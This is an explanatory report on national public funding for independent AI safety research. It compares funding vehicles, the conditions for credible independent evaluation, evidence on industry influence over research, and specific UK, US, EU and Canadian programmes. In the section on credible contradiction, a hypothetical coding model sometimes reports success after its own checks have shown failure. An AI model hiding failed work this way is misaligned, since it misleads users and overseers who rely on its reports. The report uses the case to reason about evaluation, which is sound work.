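# Public funding for independent AI safety research: how national programmes are designed and how to judge them

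## What public funders are trying to buy

AI safety research is the study of whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended, what harm they could do, and how to prevent it. Governments fund this research mainly by giving grants to outside researchers, putting money into funds shared with foundations and companies, and employing researchers in government institutes.

AI safety researchers usually study a model, a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, such as the one behind a chatbot. Some test whether a model will help a user write malicious software. Others look inside it for the computations that lead to an answer, or work on the mathematics of how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. The field has grown fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 at the publication venues it covered (0.5% of accepted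 papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Such counts exclude work that companies don't publish.

Companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies all do AI safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on a list of 35 groups that includes Anthropic and Google, university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. They decide who else may examine their frontier models, which are the most capable models in existence at a given time.

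### Why pay for work that companies also do

One objection to public funding is that AI developers already do safety research, with better equipment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six American universities across 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities contributed to 795 of the papers and the companies to 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that some research depends on frontier models and a great deal of computing power, which outsiders often lack.

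One reply is that companies have a commercial reason not to look for, or not to publicise, findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Among the papers on generative AI that Strauss and colleagues collected, universities produced a little over twice as many as companies overall, but 53 to the companies' 8 on misinformation. These counts give the argument only limited support. High-risk uses and harms took up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, so universities neglected these subjects almost as much, even without a product to protect. The search also relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, which makes the counts less reliable.

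Public funders can also support research that nobody can sell. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) argues that the market alone will not pay for ideas without a direct financial return. Its example is Andrew Barto, whose publicly funded work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) is now part of every major AI system. The paper comes from the Computing Research Association, whose community would receive much of the money it asks for, but that interest does not weaken the Barto example. On the companies' own effort, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, offers a rough guess that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

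The strongest case for public money is that it can pay for independent checking. A developer's finding that its own model is safe may well be correct, but readers outside the company have little means of telling whether it is correct or just convenient. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies.

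Funding new ideas is different from funding checks on developers' claims. OpenAI mostly asks outside researchers for conceptual and theoretical work, in fields as different as game theory and cryptography. Much of this work is worth having, and OpenAI is probably right that companies have no special advantage in it, but very little of it could show that a specific claim about an OpenAI model is false. A government that funds only theory may get good theory and still have nobody in the country who can dispute what a developer tells it.

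The scarcer thing funders are trying to buy is a published finding that disputes a developer's claim and that outsiders have reason to believe. A programme that can produce such findings is useful even if it never does, because outsiders then have some reason to trust it when it agrees with a developer.

### Four vehicles

A research council, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), is a public body that awards research grants, usually after other researchers have reviewed the proposals. Applicants propose most of the research questions and remain employed by their universities while they do the work.

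A mission agency gives more control to its programme directors, who set a goal and pick the projects that might reach it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works this way. A director can back an odd idea that a review panel would have rejected, but a researcher whose question falls outside every director's goal has no programme to apply to.

In a pooled fund, government, foundations and sometimes companies jointly pay for one grant programme. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes one that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including ARIA, the British research council UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and the developers Anthropic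 and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

A state institute is a government body that employs its own researchers to test and study AI models. UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff and reports priority access to leading models. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI.

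### What makes a contradiction credible

Whatever the vehicle, five conditions have to hold before a project can produce a credible contradiction:

- The researchers can choose the question.
- They have the computing power to answer it.
- They can examine the model, which may mean anything from sending it questions to inspecting its internal workings.
- They can publish what they find.
- They do not depend for their next job or grant on the company they criticise.

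These conditions overlap with existing definitions of independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their equipment. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough for them to keep doing so. The paper also draws on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that calls for adequate access, computing power and time, and for control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. The condition about jobs and grants is close to what the researcher Meredith Whittaker calls structural capture. In her account, researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future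 access, even if nobody censors them.

A hypothetical example shows what each condition contributes. A developer announces that its coding model never hides a failed task from the user. A university team doubts this, and the team is right. About once in 5,000 tasks, the model reports success after its own checks have shown a failure.

If the team's funder pays only for projects on AI in hospitals, nobody looks for the false reports. If the budget covers 200 test runs, the team has about a 4% chance of seeing a false report, and it would need some 15,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If the team can send the model tasks but cannot inspect its internal workings, it may collect false reports and still be unable to rebut the developer's claim that the model mistook failure for success. If the access contract gives the developer a veto over publication, the developer can block the paper. If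 the lead author is waiting to hear about a job at the developer, she has a reason to call the result a rare glitch and move it to an appendix.

How much the conditions matter depends on the claim in dispute. If the developer had said that its model never gives a false report, one example that anyone could reproduce would have refuted it, whoever funded the work. Testing claims about how often something happens, or why, requires much more. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about access. They say that tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs are too weak for many safety questions, but that whether this limits a given evaluation depends on the property it is meant to assess.

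Their evidence comes from twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. In three of these, African researchers designed the evaluation but relied on outside companies for the resources to run it, and the coders rated none of the three above partial independence. Only two projects earned a high rating, and in both the researchers controlled the design and the resources. The authors acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions and that twelve cases prove little. Still, it is encouraging for small funders that both highly rated projects were cheap. One used about 20 hours of processor time for its main study, and the other ran on university hardware and rented cloud machines with no external funding. But both addressed modest questions about language performance, and neither needed access to the internals of a frontier model.

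### Independence from companies and from government

A programme can be independent of companies without being independent of government, or the reverse. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three developers were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. Ministers could not tell such a body what to examine, but it would be meant to judge the conduct of the companies that founded it.

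Taxpayers pay the salaries at a state institute, so no developer can cancel them. But a minister can still redirect the work, or withhold a report that would embarrass a company the government hopes will build a data centre. The institute also depends partly on companies, because its staff need developers to give them access to the models.

A university researcher with a research council grant may be free of both pressures until the project needs a frontier model. Pooled funds with corporate money are harder to classify. OpenAI states that its contribution to the Alignment Project does not influence how the fund selects projects. That may be true, but the assurance comes from the donor and does not address whether applicants who hope for money in a later round will avoid annoying a donor.

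### Comparing programmes

A funder can compare national programmes on four features. The first is agenda independence, which is researchers' freedom to study questions that neither a company nor a minister would choose for them. It depends on who writes the call for proposals and who can cancel a project halfway.

Both the amount of computing power a researcher has and who owns it matter. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as the researcher's own for the funded period, but treat free credits from a cloud company as only partly the researcher's own, because the company can withdraw them.

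Retaining staff matters because experience is slow to build and developers hire from the same pool. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Some people move the other way, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who now work at the UK AI Security Institute.

Reliance on developers' cooperation is the hardest of the four to remove. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That access would be generous, but Anthropic could presumably end it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer is less able to restrict them if the evaluators find something worrying. The right to publish is relevant to several of these features, since either a funder's grant terms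 or a developer's access agreement can remove it.

Institutes that look alike on paper can differ greatly in what they do. Their international network lists ten members in its best-practice guide (NAAIMES, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan and colleagues coded what each member did in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. There is no record of the Canadian AI Safety Institute or its Kenyan counterpart running models in any of the three, although Kenya's staff built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which a lead institute then ran. The records do not show whether either country wanted this arrangement.

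The most recent wider survey of countries is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It uses public documents up to 31 August 2026 to place each of 24 countries in one of five tiers on 22 indicators of readiness to govern advanced AI. On safety research capacity, 11 of the 24 reach the top two tiers. These tiers require a national safety research body or programme, an official research report since 2024, and either dedicated research funding or an official method of risk assessment.

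At least 11 of these countries have an institute or something like one. The true number may be higher, because a country with an institute but no report is placed in the third tier. It is unclear how many have a dedicated fund, because the assessors checked every country for one but published no separate count, and a country can earn the same grade with an official risk assessment method instead. A second indicator, on the resources that governments commit to AI governance, has 7 of 24 countries in the top two tiers. It mostly covers how a government manages its own use of AI and contains little about research.

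The World Internet Conference warns against reading the results as a ranking, and notes that not finding evidence of an arrangement does not prove that a country lacks it. Contributors included developers such as Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also helped write the assessment, which covers bodies of its kind.

The larger problem for a funder interested in credible contradiction is that the research indicator does not cover who sets the questions, how much money there is, what computing power and model access the researchers have, whether they may publish, or how long they stay. A country could reach the top tier with an institute whose staff had never used a frontier model and needed a minister's consent to release a paper. A country with no national research body, official risk method or official report would land in the fourth tier of five,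 even if its universities had publicly refuted a developer's safety claim.

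## What is known about how funders influence findings

Paying for independence makes sense only if the source of funding affects what researchers find. The best evidence that it does comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and that trials within one area are often similar enough to compare.

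### Medicine

The main review is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Cochrane is a non-profit network that compiles medical evidence. The review includes 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, though each figure below draws on only some of them.

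Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a drug, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would be expected to favour it. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach overall conclusions that favoured the product (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The review's results on harms are inconclusive, because only four papers had usable data and the interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Their search ended in 2015.

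The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored trials did as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the drug). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A funder who relied on a checklist of good methods would probably miss the cause of the difference.

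Newer data on prominent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that companies funded alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). Shared funding may have restrained the sponsors, or companies may have chosen to fund trials alone when they were most confident in the drug.

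It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A drug trial tests a product that the sponsor sells, and its result is plainly good or bad for the sponsor, whereas much AI safety research tests no product. In that respect it is closer to laboratory biology, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* warns that much less is known about the effects of company funding in that field.

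### AI and social media

Studies of AI research have mostly measured who pays, which papers attract citations and which topics get attention. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences, with data ending in 2022. Companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funder.

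Funding explains only about 1.8% of the variation in citations between individual papers. The study gives the figure as 13.3%, but that comes from the correlation (0.133), which has to be squared to give the share of variance explained. The study also describes company-funded research as insular because company-funded papers cite other company-funded work about 2 percentage points more than other papers do. By the same measure, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers favoured work from their own group even more. These results don't show whether company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit companies.

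Strauss and colleagues, whose comparison of five companies and six universities appeared earlier, come closer to answering that question by looking at topics. They sorted papers by where the authors work, so a paper by university researchers counts as a university paper even if Google funded it. The table shows how many papers each group published on five topics, and what share of the group's generative AI papers each count represents.

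| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical uses | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, but would have published about 23 at the universities' rate. They published on hallucinations and coding errors at twice the universities' rate. A commercial explanation fits both differences, because customers notice when a model invents a fact, while the victims of a phishing campaign are usually not the company's customers. It does not fit persuasion and addiction, on which both groups published about equally little. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities',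 so the companies did not neglect safety in general.

Research on social media is a useful comparison because, as in AI, companies control the product and most of the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, counting grants, jobs and joint papers with company staff. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a link recent enough for the journal to require disclosure. Only 20% of the papers disclosed a link anywhere in the text.

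The researchers also sorted the papers into five clusters by topic. Papers with company links were unusually common in the cluster on how people share misinformation, which leaned towards experiments with false headlines, and scarce in the cluster on platform dynamics. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users, but the researchers say they cannot show definitively that funding caused it. They also define a link broadly, so a Microsoft grant from three years earlier counts even if the paper is about Twitter.

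### How influence works without fraud

The same four researchers had set out the possible mechanisms a few months earlier in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). They argue from historical cases that companies can distort a field even when every published result is honest.

A company can influence which questions researchers study by paying for sound research on other causes of the harm linked to its product. Coca-Cola funded work on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, but the public learned more about them, relative to sugar and cigarettes, than it otherwise would have.

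A choice of method can favour a funder and still pass the standard checks. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) lists several examples from drug research, such as comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of its rival, or measuring a convenient substitute for the outcome that matters to patients. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. An early company study of Facebook and well-being treated results as significant at p < 0.1. A later collaboration between Meta and academics found that leaving Facebook was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with p = 0.015. After correction for the many outcomes tested, the figure rose to 0.076 and the team reported no significant effect, although the result would have counted as significant under the early study's threshold. Correcting for multiple tests is good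 practice, so this does not show that anyone was hiding an effect, but it does show that the choice of threshold can determine whether a study reports one.

The company may also control the product being studied. During the research on the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the published papers did not initially disclose them. A team that studies an AI model over the internet has a similar problem, because the developer can change the model during the study.

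Companies can suppress findings most easily when the researchers are their own employees. Four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Outside researchers can face restrictions too. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, report that agreements limiting academic authors' independence are common in industry-funded trials. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication.

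Whittaker warns that researchers may also censor themselves to protect their future access. X gave them reason to worry when it told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Such self-censorship is plausible but poorly measured, because there is no record of the papers researchers decide not to write.

### How company money can steer public grants

The last mechanism matters most to a public funder, because public grants can make it worse. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates it with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

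Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he took company money, so the money had not corrupted him. It did let him publish a great deal, and he and others like him went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By the lower estimates, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people. Many of the company-funded researchers had also held grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research.

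Holman and Bruner then simulated the process. In their model, 20 scientists compare two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each scientist measures success slightly differently, so some honestly get results that favour the worse treatment. A company that sells the worse treatment pays those scientists to run extra trials. Newcomers copy the methods of established scientists, favouring the most productive scientists. Although money never changes any scientist's judgement, the group settles on the better treatment less often than it would without the company's funding, and this effect grows as the company spends more.

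The model also includes a public funder that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials in a round. Suppose two scientists could each run 60, and the company pays the one whose method it likes to run 20 more. She runs 80 and qualifies for a public grant, but her equally able colleague does not. In the simulations, the public funder's rule made the bias worse. The group did much better when the public funder ignored company-funded trials in deciding who deserved a grant.

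Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real funder could tell which work to ignore, and the social media study suggests that they are right to worry. Of its 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with a link that the journal's rules covered. The pair propose awarding some grants at random instead. They simulated 100 scientists and a company that has to learn from results which scientists are useful to it. The company could still pull the group away from the truth, but adding a funder that chose at random made this harder. They did not compare random grants with grants based on merit, and they call for more modelling before anyone commits to the idea. Existing lottery schemes mostly draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check.

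In both models, the company's power depends on scientists using different methods. Beyermann, in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that drug approval rules limit industry's influence partly by reducing that variety. AI safety researchers have far fewer agreed tests, which probably gives developers more methods to choose from. But forcing agreement early would be a poor remedy, because the field might settle on the wrong test.

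### Other explanations

Companies may simply fund better work. Gnewuch and colleagues note that firms recruit researchers who already have wide networks, and that company papers often introduce tools that many others then cite. In the social media study, authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a company link. Companies may have sought out prominent researchers, or company data and money may have made those researchers prominent. Drug companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work, which could explain many of the favourable results in the Cochrane review. It does not as easily explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed less well with their results.

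Limited access to data could explain why universities publish little on some topics. They cannot easily study how people use a deployed chatbot, because the developer holds the conversation logs and incident reports. The companies have this data, so if they published little on misinformation, the reason must be something else, perhaps a lack of interest, a fear of lawsuits, or a habit of keeping such work internal.

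The medical evidence seems strong enough for a funder to act on. The AI evidence supports a weaker claim, that company researchers publish less on some subjects that are awkward for their employers. None of these studies shows that company-funded AI safety papers reach more favourable findings than independent papers on the same question. Testing that would require safety claims that both company-funded and independent teams have examined, and there are still few of those.

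### What public money changes

Public funding is most effective against the suppression of findings by a sponsor. A research council has no product to protect and can guarantee the right to publish in its grant terms, though a developer's access agreement can still limit that right.

A public grant replaces a company's preferences about which questions to study with those of the public funder. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. They write that past grants mainly targeted technical work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their examples are a company programme, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, and a government one, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project,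 to which OpenAI also contributes.

The remark about past grants is the authors' own interpretation, not a survey result, and all of them do research with human participants. One interviewee who reviews grant proposals had seen promising movement towards work on AI's social effects. But the costs interviewees reported make the preference for computational work easy to understand. One put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. A funder who counts papers per dollar will favour computational work without meaning to. Researchers' own preferences add to this, and changing the funder would not change what they propose. In the survey, technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies over other methods than social researchers did.

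Governments can also stop funding a subject altogether. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that US federal grants for misinformation research totalled $267 million under the Biden administration, and that the government has since cut back or eliminated such funding. Foundations have interests too. Three of them funded the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, which criticises companies for neglecting harms from deployed products. A company could fairly ask who chose the comparison's categories, though the funding is no reason to doubt its counts.

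A public grant gives researchers more freedom over methods, though they still inherit the tests that earlier funders made popular. It does less to reduce self-censorship, because grants usually end after a few years, and researchers who expect to need data or a job from a developer have the same reason to be cautious whoever funds them now.

The advantage of company-backed applicants is the mechanism that a public funder can most easily make worse, but the funder could also address it by asking applicants to list all company support, including free computing and special access, and taking that support into account when comparing publication records. Relying on existing disclosures would not be enough. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic journal editors, they found that published declarations and company announcements had revealed only 14% of the years in which the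 editors had received company funding.

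## Funding through research councils and mission agencies

Research councils and mission agencies both decide what to fund without giving AI companies a formal say. They differ in how fast they work and in who can end a line of work.

### How a council grant works

The council starts by publishing a call for proposals, which may accept any topic within a discipline or set a theme, such as AI in healthcare. Eligibility rules mostly limit funding to universities and recognised research institutes, which leaves out many of the small non-profits that work on AI safety.

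The council then sends each eligible proposal to several researchers in the field for peer review, and applicants can often reply to the reviews. A panel ranks the proposals, and the council funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out. The award goes to the university, which employs the staff and accounts for the spending. The researchers report on their progress, typically once a year and again at the end.

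This process is slow. NSF aims to tell most applicants the outcome within six months. The European Research Council (ERC) closed its 2025 competition for early-career researchers in October 2024 and announced the winners in September 2025. If a decision took six months, hiring took three months and the work took a year, a project would have its first result 21 months after the application.

Developers release models much faster than that. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director David Dalrymple spoke of four or five frontier models over the previous 12 months. At that rate, developers would release seven to nine more before the project had results to report.

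Funding delays do the most damage to findings about a particular model. If a team shows that a coding model hides its failures, the developer can reply that it withdrew that model a year ago. A general method for detecting hidden failures, or a test that anyone can rerun on the current model, stays useful much longer. Long grants also help, because a researcher who already has five years of funding can start studying a new model the week it comes out. A council that wants timely evidence against developers' claims should probably give longer grants a higher priority than cutting a month from its review.

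Still, the review can be much shorter. UK AISI's *Grants* sets out a timetable for its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. Applicants hear within two to four weeks whether they are shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks on a full application and get a decision within another four. The process should take about ten weeks at most, and the project starts within two weeks of signing the agreement.

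This speed comes with some loss of independence in setting the research agenda. A "research sponsor" from UK AISI's staff works with each shortlisted applicant to refine the proposal, so the funder helps shape the research question before it makes the award. This may well improve the proposals. But UK AISI needs developers' goodwill to get access to their models, and an applicant who wants to embarrass one of them might receive less encouragement. The fund also pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A five-person non-profit may be unable to wait for the money, though a university easily can.

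### Who sets the theme

British governments have long accepted the Haldane principle, named after Lord Haldane, whose committee reported in 1918. It usually means that researchers, not ministers, should choose which projects to fund. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the principle when they fund or direct UKRI. The Act defines it narrowly, as the idea that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review.

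That definition leaves ministers free to set themes. A minister should not reject a proposal to test a company's chatbot for deception because they dislike it, but they can put the year's money into AI for drug discovery, leaving no funding call open to that proposal. Every funded project would still have passed an honest peer review, so the minister would not have breached the Haldane principle.

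Themed research funding is becoming more important in Britain. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that UKRI would stop confirming overall settlements for its seven research councils in the usual way. It would instead divide its £9.2 billion budget for 2026-27 into four "buckets", including one for curiosity-driven research and one for strategic government and societal priorities. Money for curiosity-driven work would stay broadly flat, while spending on AI would rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030.

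There is a reasonable case for letting ministers choose research themes. They answer to voters for the money, and a field as small as AI safety might never win much in open competition against larger disciplines. The argument against themes is that nobody knows in advance which research will matter. Taufer and colleagues trace Barto's work on reinforcement learning to NSF programmes in robotics, AI and cognitive science, and it is very unlikely that a minister in the 1990s would have chosen that work as the way to improve chatbots.

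### How much of the money concerns safety

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, its largest single area of investment. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, this sum includes work UKRI will do on behalf of the science ministry, and the plans for that work may still change.

It is unclear how much of this money will go to safety. UKRI divides its AI strategy into six priority areas, and safety research falls mainly under "championing responsible and trustworthy AI", alongside explainability, the reduction of bias and social measures for responsible deployment. UKRI gives no budget for that area or for safety within it. By contrast, the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* earmarks up to £137 million for using AI in research. Even 1% of UKRI's £1.6 billion would pay for 80 safety grants of £200,000.

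UKRI also wants Britain to attract frontier labs and multinational investment by 2031, and it plans to design doctoral and fellowship schemes jointly with industry. It can still fund a study that contradicts one of those labs, but a funder trying to attract a company has a reason to find such a study inconvenient. Peer reviewers can protect the study only if someone issues a funding call that covers it.

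In the United States, the larger worry is whether the money will last. NSF had a budget of about $9 billion in 2025. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut this to $3.9 billion, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. Researchers spent much of a year not knowing whether the cut would happen. In spring 2025 NSF also terminated more than 1,000 grants, including some for research on misinformation, and courts later ordered it to restore some of them. NSF had selected the projects through peer review, but that did not stop the government from cancelling them.

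NSF's largest AI awards go to its national institutes, groups of universities working on a shared subject. In 2025 NSF announced $100 million, with contributions from the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel, for five institutes and a hub to connect the network. Their subjects include new materials, drug discovery and school teaching. One institute, led by Brown University, aims to make AI assistants safer and more effective, and another will work partly on model reliability. NSF ran its dedicated safety programme jointly with the foundation Open Philanthropy.

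The European Union separates the two ways of choosing a subject more clearly. The ERC sets no themes and judges proposals on scientific excellence alone, so a researcher can propose to test a developer's claims without waiting for a suitable call. Most of the rest of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, pays consortia to work on topics that the European Commission sets in a work programme. AI safety researchers can apply to both, though an ERC computer science panel will compare their proposals with the best work in the whole discipline.

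Canada makes a similar division within a single safety programme. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and two streams of work. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also runs much of the national AI strategy, manages researcher-led projects, and the National Research Council, a government body, carries out government-directed ones. The arrangement is sensible on paper because a ministry can get answers to its own questions without deciding what other researchers study. Its value depends on whether the researcher-led stream keeps its funding when budgets tighten.

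The table compares individual awards, using figures from UKRI, AISI and NSF, and from the contract lists that ARIA (2025) and ARIA (2026) published.

| Programme | Size of awards | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Turing AI Fellowships (UKRI, November 2026) | Over £39 million for 20 fellows, or about £2 million each | Mostly AI applied to other fields |
| AI institutes (NSF, 2025) | $100 million for five institutes and a hub | Mostly AI applied to science, health and teaching |
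| ERC Starting Grants | Usually up to €1.5 million over five years | Any |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK AISI with UKRI) | 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 | Risks from AI in infrastructure and social systems |
| Challenge Fund (UK AISI, opened March 2025) | £50,000 to £200,000 | AI security and safety, including misuse and safeguards |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Examples: £99,975 for 3 months, £186,017 for 6 months, £994,424 for 15 months | Mathematical guarantees for AI-produced systems |

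The two British grant schemes devoted to safety offer about a tenth of what a Turing fellow receives. Among the fellows UKRI describes, the one whose work is closest to safety is Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford. Monroe will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events. This could help find rare failures in language models, but it is mainly a physics project.

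A grant of £200,000 pays for one or two researchers for about a year. That is enough for many useful tests, as the two cheap African evaluations showed, but not for a team to spend several years learning to examine the internals of large models. UK AISI can add computing power in some cases, and public supercomputers may help, but a new researcher's contract would still end just as they became good at the work.

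The theme also limits what the Systemic AI Safety Grants, UK AISI's first grant scheme, can contribute. The grants fund research on how AI affects financial markets, healthcare, energy grids and other systems people rely on. A good project might show that many banks using the same model would all sell at once. This would be important, but it wouldn't contradict any developer's claims, because no developer has promised that this won't happen.

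### A mission agency: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

A programme director at ARIA identifies a neglected area, writes a "thesis" on what research could achieve there, and picks teams to do that research. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 15 programmes and total spending of £152.3 million for the year, against an authorised limit of £183.9 million. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because directors are meant to stop work that is not succeeding.

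Its main AI safety programme is Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years developing the idea, launched it in 2024. He wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped that if this succeeded, governments and companies might agree to use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that provides such guarantees.

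To use an AI system to balance an electricity grid, for example, researchers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they do not know about it. They would then write a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI system would propose a way to run the grid and provide a certificate, which is a proof that the proposal meets the specification. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but a small, trusted program can check it quickly. People would still have to trust the model and the specification, but not the AI system.

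Dalrymple originally divided the programme into tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy. In April 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the machine learning part (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). It paid a handful of teams to develop full plans, then offered a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025 (*TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, 2025).

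ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. One of the colleagues, the chief technology officer, asked why they should not stop immediately. The chief executive agreed to stop during a call soon afterwards.

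ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the agency then dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems such as energy grids and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Under it, the programme moved the £18 million into the tools and gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers, which had come to look unlikely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

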